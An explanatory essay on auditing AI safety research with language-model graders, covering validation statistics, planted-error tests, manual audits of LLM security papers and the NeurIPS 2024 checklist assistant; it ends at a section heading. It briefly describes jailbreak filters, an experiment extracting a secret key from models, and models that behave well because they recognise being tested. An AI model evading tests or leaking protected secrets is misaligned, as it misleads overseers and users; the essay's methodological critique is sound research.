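# Using language models to audit the quality of AI safety research

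## What an audit of research measures, and why AI safety is hard to audit

An audit of research is a systematic check of a body of papers against stated criteria, for example whether clinical trials name their main outcome in advance or whether computer science papers release their code. When people do the reading, the number of papers an audit can cover depends on how much time they have. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read a paper and list its faults for well under a dollar. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes expect this to lead to an audit of the whole scholarly record, which they think will find some fraud and a much larger amount of ordinary error.

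AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Alignment research, its technical core, deals with keeping the aims and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values. Much of this work appears quickly and without peer review, in which other experts scrutinise a paper before publication. That leaves more to check afterwards, and a language model is an obvious candidate for checking it because it can read thousands of papers. The value of its judgements depends on what the auditors ask it and how they test its answers.

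### Four questions about one paper

An auditor can ask whether a paper reports its method, whether the method is sound, whether the claims match the results, and whether the results replicate. The answers can differ widely for a single paper. In an invented example, a team builds a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chat model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. The filter blocks 97 of the 100 jailbreak prompts the team tries. In the abstract, the team announces a defence that protects language models against jailbreaks.

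The team prints all 100 prompts in an appendix, names the model and its version, gives the rule for counting a prompt as blocked, and releases the code. The paper passes on reporting quality, which is whether a paper contains what a reader needs to judge or repeat the work.

Methodological soundness is a separate question of whether the design and analysis can support the conclusions. All 100 prompts use the same trick of asking the model to play a fictional character, and the team set the filter's threshold by trying values on those same prompts. The team never tested the filter on harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100. The sample is also small. With 97 successes in 100, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 91.5% to 99%, which is too wide to rank the filter above a rival that blocks 93. Real papers share these weaknesses. *LLM-Safety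 Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that commonly used safety test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and considers the results too noisy for reliable comparisons. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 jailbreak defences and found that performance varied significantly with the style of the attack.

The abstract's claims don't match the results, because they cover all language models and all jailbreaks, while the evidence covers one model and one type of jailbreak. This is an overstatement, a claim worded more strongly or broadly than the evidence allows. It is a separate fault from the weak design. If the abstract had claimed only that the filter blocked 97 of 100 role-play prompts on one model, it would have matched the results, but the experiment would have been just as weak.

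Now suppose a second team runs the released code and gets 97 again, then writes 100 fresh jailbreaks and sees the filter block 61. The rerun confirms that the code does what the paper describes, but the fresh prompts show that the finding does not hold beyond the original set. The team had to run experiments to learn either result, and people who run experiments can also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes one such mistake in a reproduction project at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers withdrew their verdict that a paper's result was incorrect after they noticed that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

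### From a pile of papers to a percentage

In a model-run audit, the auditors usually start by searching for papers with terms fixed in advance, so that they cannot pick papers to suit a conclusion. They write a codebook, a set of rules for when to give each label. A model grader, a language model that assigns a label, score or written judgement, then applies the codebook to each paper and quotes the passage behind each label. People label a sample of the same papers without seeing the model's answers. The auditors compare the two sets of labels, adjust the overall rates for the grader's known errors, and report the results.

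In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) followed most of these steps on machine-learning papers in which one language model scores the output of others. Five search queries, fixed before anyone read a paper, returned 628 papers. Anand drew 320 at random, coded 312 successfully and found 227 that reported a relevant comparison, so the published rates are based on those 227. The grader had to quote the text word for word or answer "not stated", and was not allowed to infer. Two earlier coding programs, which searched for word patterns, had failed validation because they could not tell a repeated training run from a repeated evaluation.

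The audit found that 91.2% of the papers named the model that did the scoring, 45.8% reported any statistical uncertainty, and 19.8% stated whether the authors had run the evaluation more than once. These figures measure reporting, and Anand notes that missing disclosure does not make a conclusion wrong. Anand also checked some conclusions. Seventeen of the papers claimed an improvement on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, with a median gain of 0.17 points on a five-point scale. All seventeen gains were smaller than the difference a single model judge can reliably detect on that test, which Anand measured at about 0.54 points.

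Requiring a quotation makes a positive label easy to verify, since a person can look up the sentence. A "not stated" label is harder to verify because it has no quotation, so anyone who doubts it must search the entire paper. Codebooks therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, scored alignment papers 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles, with instructions to choose the lower score unless the paper contained explicit evidence for the higher one. Two human coders agreed on 83% of the scores, but the comparison covered only three papers.

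### Agreement and what it hides

Suppose people read 100 papers and find a certain flaw in six of them. Their judgements serve as reference labels, which the test treats as correct. A model grader reads the same papers and flags eight.

| | People: flaw present | People: no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the paper | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Grader does not flag it | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

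Precision is the share of flagged papers that have a real problem, here 2 of 8, or 25%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of papers with a real problem that the grader flags, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Specificity is the share of problem-free papers that the grader does not flag, here 88 of 94, or 94%. The grader and people agree on 90 of the 100 papers (2 + 88), so raw agreement is 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random while keeping their own proportions. If the grader flags 8% of papers and the people flag 6%, both would flag a paper by chance with probability 0.08 × 0.06, and both would pass it with probability 0.92 × 0.94. These add up to a p_e of about 0.87, so an observed agreement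 of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with the people 94% of the time and have a kappa of zero. If the grader and the people each flagged half the papers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Real coders produce such figures too. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts labelled items that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the extraction of reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 alongside exact agreement of 78.6% and notes that statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox. A low kappa on a rare label can therefore come from careful coders. Some researchers switch to an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half, which raised the experts'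 0.067 to 0.853. But in the table above, the adjusted kappa would be 0.80 for a grader that misses two thirds of the flaws, a failure that precision and recall show directly.

When flaws are rare, a random validation sample also contains too few of them to be informative. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts on a social network for AI agents, looked for a type of claim that occurred in 5.7% of records. A random sample of 100 records would have contained about six positives, so the study compared its two model coders on a sample in which half the records were positive. Oversampling positives makes the recall estimate more stable but inflates precision. A grader with 80% recall and 90% specificity has a precision of 89% when half the papers are flawed, but only about 33% when 5.7% are.

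### Planted errors

Human reference labels are also flawed because people miss errors. If a grader finds a mistake that no human reader noticed, it counts as a false alarm. A planted-error test avoids this by inserting known flaws into papers and counting how many the grader finds.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 error types. The first set was too easy for current models, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. Each system reviewed the papers, and another language model matched its comments to the planted errors. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, including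 a deleted statement that the authors had disclosed all their measures and exclusions.

These figures measure only recall. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has each system review a clean copy of every paper as well as three altered ones. Its 30 papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, contain 357 planted errors at three levels of severity. Comments on the clean copies give an estimate of false alarms, although a published paper may have real flaws.

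The result also depends on which model writes the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) had two models write errors that would invalidate a paper's claims, then filtered out the invalid and the easy ones. About 74% of the errors from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro survived the filters, compared with 15% of those from GPT 5. The type of error matters as much. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used altered numbers, reversed conclusions and figure descriptions that no longer matched the figures, all of which leave a contradiction for a grader to notice, whereas a deletion may not. The worst faults of the invented jailbreak paper are omissions, which are also harder to notice. The team never tested harmless requests or another style of attack, and it held back no prompts for the final test.

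Graders that give an overall mark can be even less sensitive to errors. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), model graders gave an earthquake-data project an average of 95%. They gave 93% to a copy that presented an association as a causal effect. Of seven planted errors, only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially.

### The AI safety literature

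Research on AI safety appears as conference papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, and only the conference papers have routinely passed peer review. Preprints are papers posted publicly before review or without it, mostly on arXiv. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 1,898 papers on all subjects in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, found that 36% existed only as preprints. One of these was AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that had more than 2,600 citations. In the narrower field of agent security, 37 of the 50 papers that *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) collected were preprints.

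An audit can easily miss company reports and forum posts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. It had to copy research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites because OpenAlex, a large open index of papers, omits work that appears only there. It excluded system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's behaviour and risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed only peer-reviewed work and acknowledged that this misses preprints, often the first outlet for safety research, as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where part of the field holds its discussions. An auditor who searches only conference proceedings will likewise cover only work that has passed peer review.

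Unreviewed work also circulates beyond specialists. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that 41.9% of citations to research articles in public comments to regulators on AI rules were to preprints.

Closed models make replication difficult because their developers keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) private, sell access over the internet, and can change a model without changing its name. Litvak therefore had to record the date of each run. In Anand's audit, only 38.8% of papers specified the version of the model that did the scoring. Navaie observes that commercial confidentiality increasingly covers the most capable systems, and that safety researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold material such as working attacks. A codebook that treats every gap as poor reporting would penalise that caution. Navaie's codebook gives full marks for transparency to authors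 who list what they withheld, justify it, offer a way to get access, and say when they will reconsider.

The soundness of safety claims is also hard to judge. One success shows that a model can do something, but a claim that it will not do something has to hold for more inputs than anyone can test, including those an adversary would choose. A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Navaie argues that such claims need adversarial checking by outsiders, and found in a pilot of ten alignment papers that none cited independent verification.

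Human checking has fallen further behind the volume of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to that month, according to Avasthi (2026). On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while the server improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours of volunteer moderators. The moderators check a paper's scope, form and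 general scholarly standard but do not referee it, so a lower volume would not by itself get any paper reviewed.

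## What human readers found in alignment and security papers

Two manual audits show what a model grader would have to detect. One covers 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and computer security. The other covers fewer than twenty alignment papers, but it uses criteria written for safety claims.

### Nine pitfalls in security research

For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues searched eight leading conferences in security and software engineering for papers from 2023 and 2024. A keyword search produced more than 1,000 candidates, and manual screening left 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the main contribution. Only 14 fall under what Evertz and colleagues call generative AI safety, while 24 deal with the security of language models and 34 use the models for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities in code.

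The auditors looked for nine pitfalls, five of which bear most directly on safety research. These include model ambiguity, which means that a paper doesn't identify its model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one. A name such as GPT-4 covers several snapshots, or versions released on different dates, and people often run open models in quantised form, with the weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Data leakage means that a model saw test material during training. The surrogate fallacy is a kind of overstatement, such as testing an attack on a small open model and claiming that it works on GPT. Prompt sensitivity is a problem in papers that use one fixed or generic prompt for every model, even though a change of wording can alter the results.

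The fifth pitfall, label inaccuracy, arises when researchers let a language model label their data, or decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, and don't check its decisions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges' decisions with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges' accuracy on attacked models often fell close to chance. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends checking about 100 of the judge's decisions by hand for each new attack or defence.

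Fifteen researchers read the 72 papers, with two judging each paper independently and then meeting to settle their differences. They checked each paper for nine pitfalls, making 648 judgements in all, and referred 25 of these to a larger group. They labelled a pitfall "present" if it ran through the whole paper and "partly present" if it affected only some of the work. They used "likely present" when they had strong grounds for suspicion but no explicit evidence. For instance, if a test set was online before a model's training data were collected, those data probably include it, but readers can't confirm this from the paper. The other labels were "not present", "does not apply" and "unclear from text". Because some pitfalls are hard to avoid, the readers also noted whether the authors had discussed each one.

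| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Authors discuss it | Agreement between readers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | 53 | 9 | – | 0 | 0.69 |
| Data leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Surrogate fallacy | 14 | 19 | 1 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Label inaccuracy | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.72 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall present or partly present, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the readers found or suspected. One pitfall, model ambiguity, strongly affects both figures. Under its strict rule, one missing detail, such as the level of quantisation, is enough for a "present" label. It accounts for 53 of the 134 "present" labels in the audit, and no author discussed it. The finding that every paper had a pitfall is therefore weak evidence about how many papers reached wrong conclusions.

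Pitfalls were about as common in the generative AI safety papers as in the whole set. Readers labelled 25 of the 126 possible pitfalls in them "present" (19.8%), slightly under two per paper, compared with 20.7% across all 72 papers. The rate was highest for papers on repairing vulnerabilities (27.8%) and lowest for papers on fuzzing, which is testing software with large numbers of generated inputs (15.3%). These rates leave out the "partly" and "likely" labels.

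To see whether missing version details matter, Evertz and colleagues compared versions of the same model. They gave models a secret key to protect and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 10.0% with 8-bit weights and 32.3% with 2-bit weights. They also rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose authors had identified the model only as GPT-4. The rebuilt detector caught 82% of hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot and 41% with another.

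### Suspected leakage

In the first part of the data leakage experiment, the team trained a small code model to recognise vulnerable functions in three public datasets, then repeated the training with 20% to 100% of the test set mixed into the training data. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose almost linearly with the share of the test set leaked. Leaking 20% raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11.

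In the second part, the team looked for leakage in seven commercial and open models. They showed each model the first halves of 100 functions from one of the datasets and of 100 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. No model completed any of them correctly, even when the team counted near matches. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete messages, in case its safety training was suppressing memorised text, and still recovered nothing. They concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case, though they could not rule it out. The test could miss some leakage, because a model may benefit from having seen a function that it can't reproduce.

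This result matters because 27 of the audit's 47 leakage labels are "likely present". Excluding these labels lowers the share of papers affected by leakage from 65% to 28%. The probe shows that a well-founded suspicion of leakage can turn out to be unsupported when tested. A model grader that applied the codebook perfectly would reproduce the readers' suspicions without adding evidence about whether the data had leaked.

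The readers often disagreed about leakage before they talked. The table reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, and the values for leakage and the surrogate fallacy are the lowest of the nine. The kappa paradox doesn't explain these low values, because neither label is rare. To label the surrogate fallacy, readers must judge how broad a claim is. The codebook counts an explicit claim about untested models as "present" and a vague one about "LLMs" as "partly present", and readers can easily differ over which kind they are reading. The readers settled on a single label in each case after discussion, but another team might have chosen a different one.

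The audit also contains small errors. The text gives 8 of 72 papers as 15.3% when it is 11.1%, and it reports a mean kappa of 0.55 although the nine values in its table average 0.50. The auditors deliberately report pitfalls in aggregate rather than by named paper. This protects the authors' reputations, but anyone building a model grader cannot use the published audit as a set of reference labels.

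### Eight principles for alignment papers

Navaie drew up a code of eight principles for what a safety paper should contain. Each principle is scored 0 if absent, 1 if partly met and 2 if fully met. To try out the code, Navaie scored eight influential papers, including OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and *GPT-4 Technical Report* and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI. Four are on preference learning, which trains models on judgements about which answers are better. Two are on red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures. One is on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, and one is on robustness to adversarial inputs. The table gives the mean score for each group.

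| Principle | What earns a 2 | Preference learning (4 papers) | Red-teaming (2) | Interpretability (1) | Robustness (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Code, data and evaluation pipeline, or a documented plan for withholding them | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full reporting | Failures and null results, conflicts of interest, privileged access, a channel for corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Measures and baselines that fit the claims, and a robustness check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
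| Independent verification | Replication or attack by outsiders, or a release built to support it | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Care of artefacts | A versioned release with a permanent identifier, a licence and a maintainer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | A threat model, systematic tests, and a report of successes and failures | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty accounting | A structured list of assumptions and failure modes, and a statement of remaining risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
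| Decision relevance | The limits of the claim, and guidance on when to rely on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The eight papers together earned 33 of 128 possible points. Some of the zeros reflect how demanding the code is, since it requires structured documents that few authors had any reason to write, even for papers from as early as 2017. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the table contradicts this for three of the four groups. However, a 1 on that principle requires only thorough checking by the authors themselves, so those scores are not evidence that outsiders had checked the work.

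The code is not fully settled either. The eighth principle in Navaie's first list is "epistemic hygiene", meaning habits such as labelling conjecture as conjecture, but the scoring rubric replaces it with decision relevance.

The 83% agreement between Navaie's two coders comes from 24 scores on three of these papers, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. In the weighting, a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Even if the 24 scores were independent, the 95% interval for raw agreement would run from about 64% to 93%, and scores from the same paper are not independent. Navaie chose the papers for breadth rather than at random, and presents the exercise as a test of whether the rubric is usable.

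### Ten papers and one coder

In a separate pilot, Navaie, working alone, coded ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial tests (95% interval 17% to 69%). One met the marker for transparency, and one met the marker for complete reporting (2% to 40% for each). Nine discussed their limitations substantively (60% to 98%), and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim (0% to 28%).

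These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit is z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten papers this is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. Navaie has registered a plan to study at least 30 papers with two coders. If that study also finds no independent verification in 30 papers, the upper limit will fall to 11.4%. The pilot supports the claim that independent verification is uncommon in alignment research, but its results are consistent with a true rate of either zero or one in five papers.

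An interval of this kind accounts only for chance in the choice of papers and assumes that the coder labelled each one correctly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) is an audit of studies that claim AI systems can improve themselves. Its first, AI-assisted pass over 29 studies labelled 24% as having an audit of each round of improvement. After a second coding and a discussion of disagreements, the share for the same studies was 45%, with an interval of 28% to 62%, which excludes the first estimate. Nobody has coded Navaie's ten papers a second time, so the size of any labelling error there is unknown.

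A paper's score can depend as much on the standard a coder applies as on who the coder is. Nine of the ten pilot papers met the standard for limitations, while all eight papers in the rubric audit scored zero on uncertainty accounting. The pilot required only a substantive discussion of limitations, but the rubric requires a structured account of assumptions and remaining risk. A limitations section can also omit the most important faults, which would fit how rarely the security authors discussed their own pitfalls.

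### Should safety claims need stricter evidence?

Navaie argues that they should. It is difficult to show that a model will never do something, and ordinary benchmark results describe average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases.

If a model gives no harmful answer in *n* randomly chosen trials, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%, so a service that handled a million such requests a day could still give 10,000 harmful answers daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and the calculation assumes random requests, which attackers do not send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly concludes that a benchmark of practical size provides useful evidence of safety down to a certain rate of harm, which researchers can calculate, and that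 claims about lower rates need other kinds of evidence. The paper still calls it an overcorrection to treat safety benchmarks as worthless, whereas *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a critique of the benchmarks, considers them an unreliable basis for deciding whether a system is safe to deploy.

Navaie would require stronger evidence for claims with greater consequences. Exploratory work would need only to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need outside replication or adversarial testing, and a claim used to justify deployment would have to meet all eight principles. The model is aviation, where the design target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose such a number for AI, where nobody has the failure statistics to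 support one.

The most practical objection is that rigour takes money and time. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* sets out the case for small test sets, which let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and cites a study that demonstrated strong attacks with only 50 prompts. That example supports leniency for attacks more than for defences, because a few successes prove that an attack works, while 50 failures are little evidence that a defence will hold. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers at all. The LessWrong essay *quality matters most when stakes are highest* grants that time may be short but argues that high stakes call for more vigilance, because misleading or wrong research can only do harm. The objection is strong for early ideas, which Navaie's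 scheme largely exempts, and much weaker for a claim that a company uses to justify a release.

Others worry that high standards of proof delay action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that regulators who demand too much evidence will neglect some risks, and note that the same demand was used to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the dilemma that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when harms are severe, but precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. Both works address how much evidence of danger people need before they act, whereas Navaie is concerned with how much evidence of safety they need before they rely on a system. Someone can consistently act on limited evidence of danger and still require strong evidence of safety.

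Research on AI dangers needs sound methods even when weak evidence is enough to justify action. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of AI scheming, in which a model is said to pursue hidden aims, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It attributes the failure of those attempts to researcher bias and a lack of rigour. The paper recommends control conditions, clearer theories and fewer anecdotes, but accepts that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful.

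There is also no evidence yet that papers with higher scores on Navaie's rubric are more reliable. Navaie acknowledges this and proposes to test whether such papers replicate more often. If venues rewarded high scores before then, authors might learn to produce the right documents without doing better research. Navaie proposes seven safeguards against this kind of rubric gaming:

- Conferences and funders check a random sample of released code and data.
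- A lottery decides which major safety claims an outside team must verify.
- Authors publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that others can detect later changes.
- Authors keep a public channel for reporting and correcting errors.
- A public log records what authors withhold, why, and when they will reconsider.
- Red-team reports state at least the threat model, the limits on the attack and the criteria for success.
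- Authors disclose any access to models, computing power or test systems that outsiders lack.

The random checks and the lottery are the strongest of these proposals because both involve someone examining the work itself. Most of the others add documents, and Navaie concedes that a well-funded group could produce convincing ones with little real work to support them. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets to pay for outside checks.

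### What a reader can settle from the page

Model graders seem most promising for the criteria in these audits that concern what a paper states, rather than whether it is true. When Anand compared a model's codes with a person's on thirty papers, they disagreed only once on whether the authors had repeated their evaluation (kappa 0.89). Agreement was lower on whether a paper reported uncertainty (kappa 0.65). Even simple facts need a human check. Two automated coders had earlier put the share of papers with repeated evaluations at 15% and 29%, and only the human coding, at 16.7%, showed that the lower estimate was closer.

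| Criterion | What it takes to judge it |
|---|---|
| Does the paper give the exact model version? | Reading the paper and its links |
| Did the authors check model-made labels by hand? | Reading the paper |
| Are the code and data available under a stable identifier? | Reading the paper and following its links |
| Does the paper cite outside verification? | Reading the paper |
| Do the claims go beyond the models tested? | Expertise, since readers often disagree |
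| Is the robustness test severe enough for the claim? | Expertise in attacks and defences |
| Did the authors leave out unfavourable results? | A plan registered in advance, or the authors' records |
| Are the model-made labels correct? | Fresh human labelling |
| Did test data leak into training? | Training records or new experiments |
| Does the model rely on irrelevant features of the data? | New experiments |

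Readers have to calculate as well as read to check some criteria. Context truncation, another of the nine pitfalls, occurs when an input has more tokens (word fragments) than the model can process and the excess is cut off. A reader can look up the model's limit and estimate the length of the inputs. Evertz and colleagues did this for three datasets of vulnerable code and found that about half the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less. In one real case, the line that caused the vulnerability began at token 692, so a model with that limit would not have received it.

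## The checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

Authors could fix many reporting gaps if someone pointed them out before publication. Conferences use checklists to prompt them, and in 2024 NeurIPS let authors use a language model to check their answers. The experiment covered machine-learning papers in general, not safety papers, and used a model that is now outdated. Its organisers also tested how easily authors could fool the tool, and that result is more relevant to later audits than the tool's accuracy.

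### The checklist

NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, according to Keita and Homan (2026) in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. The 2024 version had 15 questions, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) print in full in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Thirteen cover the paper's claims, limitations, proofs, reproducibility, code and data, experimental settings, error bars, computing resources, ethics, social impact, safeguards against misuse, licences, and documentation, and the other two cover human participants. Authors answer each question "Yes", "No" or "NA" (not applicable) and add a short justification, which for a "Yes" should name the section that contains the material. Each question also has guidelines. For error bars, authors should state what source of variation the bars capture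 and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error.

*DUET* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reprints the checklist template and its rules. The organisers reject any submission that lacks the checklist and ask reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. Answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Most of the checklist's questions are about reporting quality. The hypothetical jailbreak team from the first section printed its prompts and released its code, so it could truthfully answer "Yes" to the questions on reproducibility, code and experimental settings. The question about claims should reveal that the team overstated its results, because the guidelines require claims to reflect how far the results generalise. The checklist has no question about whether 100 prompts that share one trick adequately test a defence.

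### An earlier test with GPT-4

In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) had already tried GPT-4 on an older version of the checklist. They selected 119 checklist questions that authors had answered "Yes" in 15 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022. One graduate student read the papers and determined the correct answers. GPT-4 could process only short texts at the time, so Liu and Shah gave it the relevant sections of each paper. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

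GPT-4's answers matched the student's in 86.6% of cases, as did the authors' own answers. Since the authors had written "Yes" every time, a program that always printed "Yes" would have been as accurate as GPT-4.

It is more informative to ask how often GPT-4 disagreed with authors who were wrong. The counts follow from the figures that Liu and Shah report:

| | Authors' "Yes" was wrong | Authors' "Yes" was right | Total |
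|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 disagreed | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4 agreed | 4 | 94 | 98 |
| Total | 16 | 103 | 119 |

GPT-4 detected wrong answers with 75% recall, 57% precision and 91% specificity. This made it more useful than the always-"Yes" program, which had the same accuracy. Eight of the nine false alarms occurred because the evidence for the right answer was missing from the text, for instance because it was in a figure. The reference labels are probably biased slightly in the authors' favour, because the student could see their answers and deferred to them on unfamiliar details.

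Liu and Shah also found in a pilot that GPT-4 gave more useful responses when asked specific questions than when asked to write a review. Shah later worked on the NeurIPS experiment, in which the assistant likewise handled one question at a time.

### How the assistant worked

Volunteers uploaded a paper and its completed checklist to a website separate from the conference's submission system. A program extracted the text and sent GPT-4 one request for each of the 15 questions. Each request contained the question, the authors' answer and justification, the official guidelines, and the paper with its appendices. For very long papers, the program sent only the first 15,000 words. GPT-4 received no figures and could not open links.

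The prompt told GPT-4 to look for discrepancies between the authors' answer and the paper, suggest a few significant improvements, and finish with a score. A score of 1 meant no issues or only mild ones, 0.5 meant the answer or paper needed improvement, and 0 meant critical issues. The organisers worried that GPT-4 was too harsh, so they gave scores of 0 and 0.5 the same orange label, "needs improvement". Only the authors saw the results.

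Goldberg and colleagues publish the assistant's comments on a paper about a collection of image datasets. The paper's authors had answered "Yes" when the checklist asked whether they discussed both positive and negative social impacts, but their justification stated that there were no negative impacts. The assistant pointed out the contradiction. It also agreed that the question about risks to human participants did not apply, but still made five suggestions, including one about the ethics of any crowdsourcing the authors might do in future.

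Every submission received between 8 and 13 orange labels out of 15, and more than half received at least 12. These labels can't separate careful papers from careless ones, although the accompanying comments may still have helped. The team did not compare the scores with human reference labels, so the experiment did not measure precision or recall.

### What the authors reported

The assistant processed 234 submissions covering 184 different papers, about 1% of the 17,491 submitted to the conference. The team received 78 replies to its post-use survey. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later abstract by the same team, reports 65 distinct replies. Of these, 46 (71%) called the assistant useful, and 46 said they would revise their paper or checklist. Before trying it, 59 of the 65 had expected it to be useful.

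Fifty-two replies described problems, most often inaccuracy (20) and excessive strictness (14). Many authors complained that the assistant had asked for information that was already in the paper. In one case it mistook a thought experiment for a real experiment and asked for details of the set-up. In another it inferred from a discussion of interpretability that the study had human participants.

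The survey can't show that the papers improved. The participants had volunteered, and most had expected to like the tool. About two thirds of the submissions had no survey reply. If all the authors who did not reply had found the assistant useless, the favourable share would have been 46 of 184 papers, or 25%. Goldberg and colleagues found no substantial difference in initial expectations between those who replied and those who did not, but satisfied users may still have been more likely to reply.

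The resubmissions are more direct evidence of what authors did. In 40 cases an author submitted the same paper twice, and in 39 of them the author changed at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. But this extra text was in the checklist, and the team did not measure changes to the papers themselves. Of the 35 authors who described specific planned changes in the survey, 14 planned to expand their justifications, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing to the paper.

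When authors rewrote a justification, the assistant's verdict improved in 13% of cases and worsened in 5%. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, the verdict improved in 7% and worsened in 12%. Changes to the manuscript may explain some of those shifts, but GPT-4 can also give different scores to the same text, and three authors complained about this.

An improved manuscript would not prove that the assistant had helped, because authors usually revise their papers in the days before a deadline. A fair test would give a random half of the volunteers access to the assistant, then ask readers to compare the finished papers without knowing which half had used it. Goldberg and colleagues also call for randomised experiments.

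### Better scores for unchanged papers

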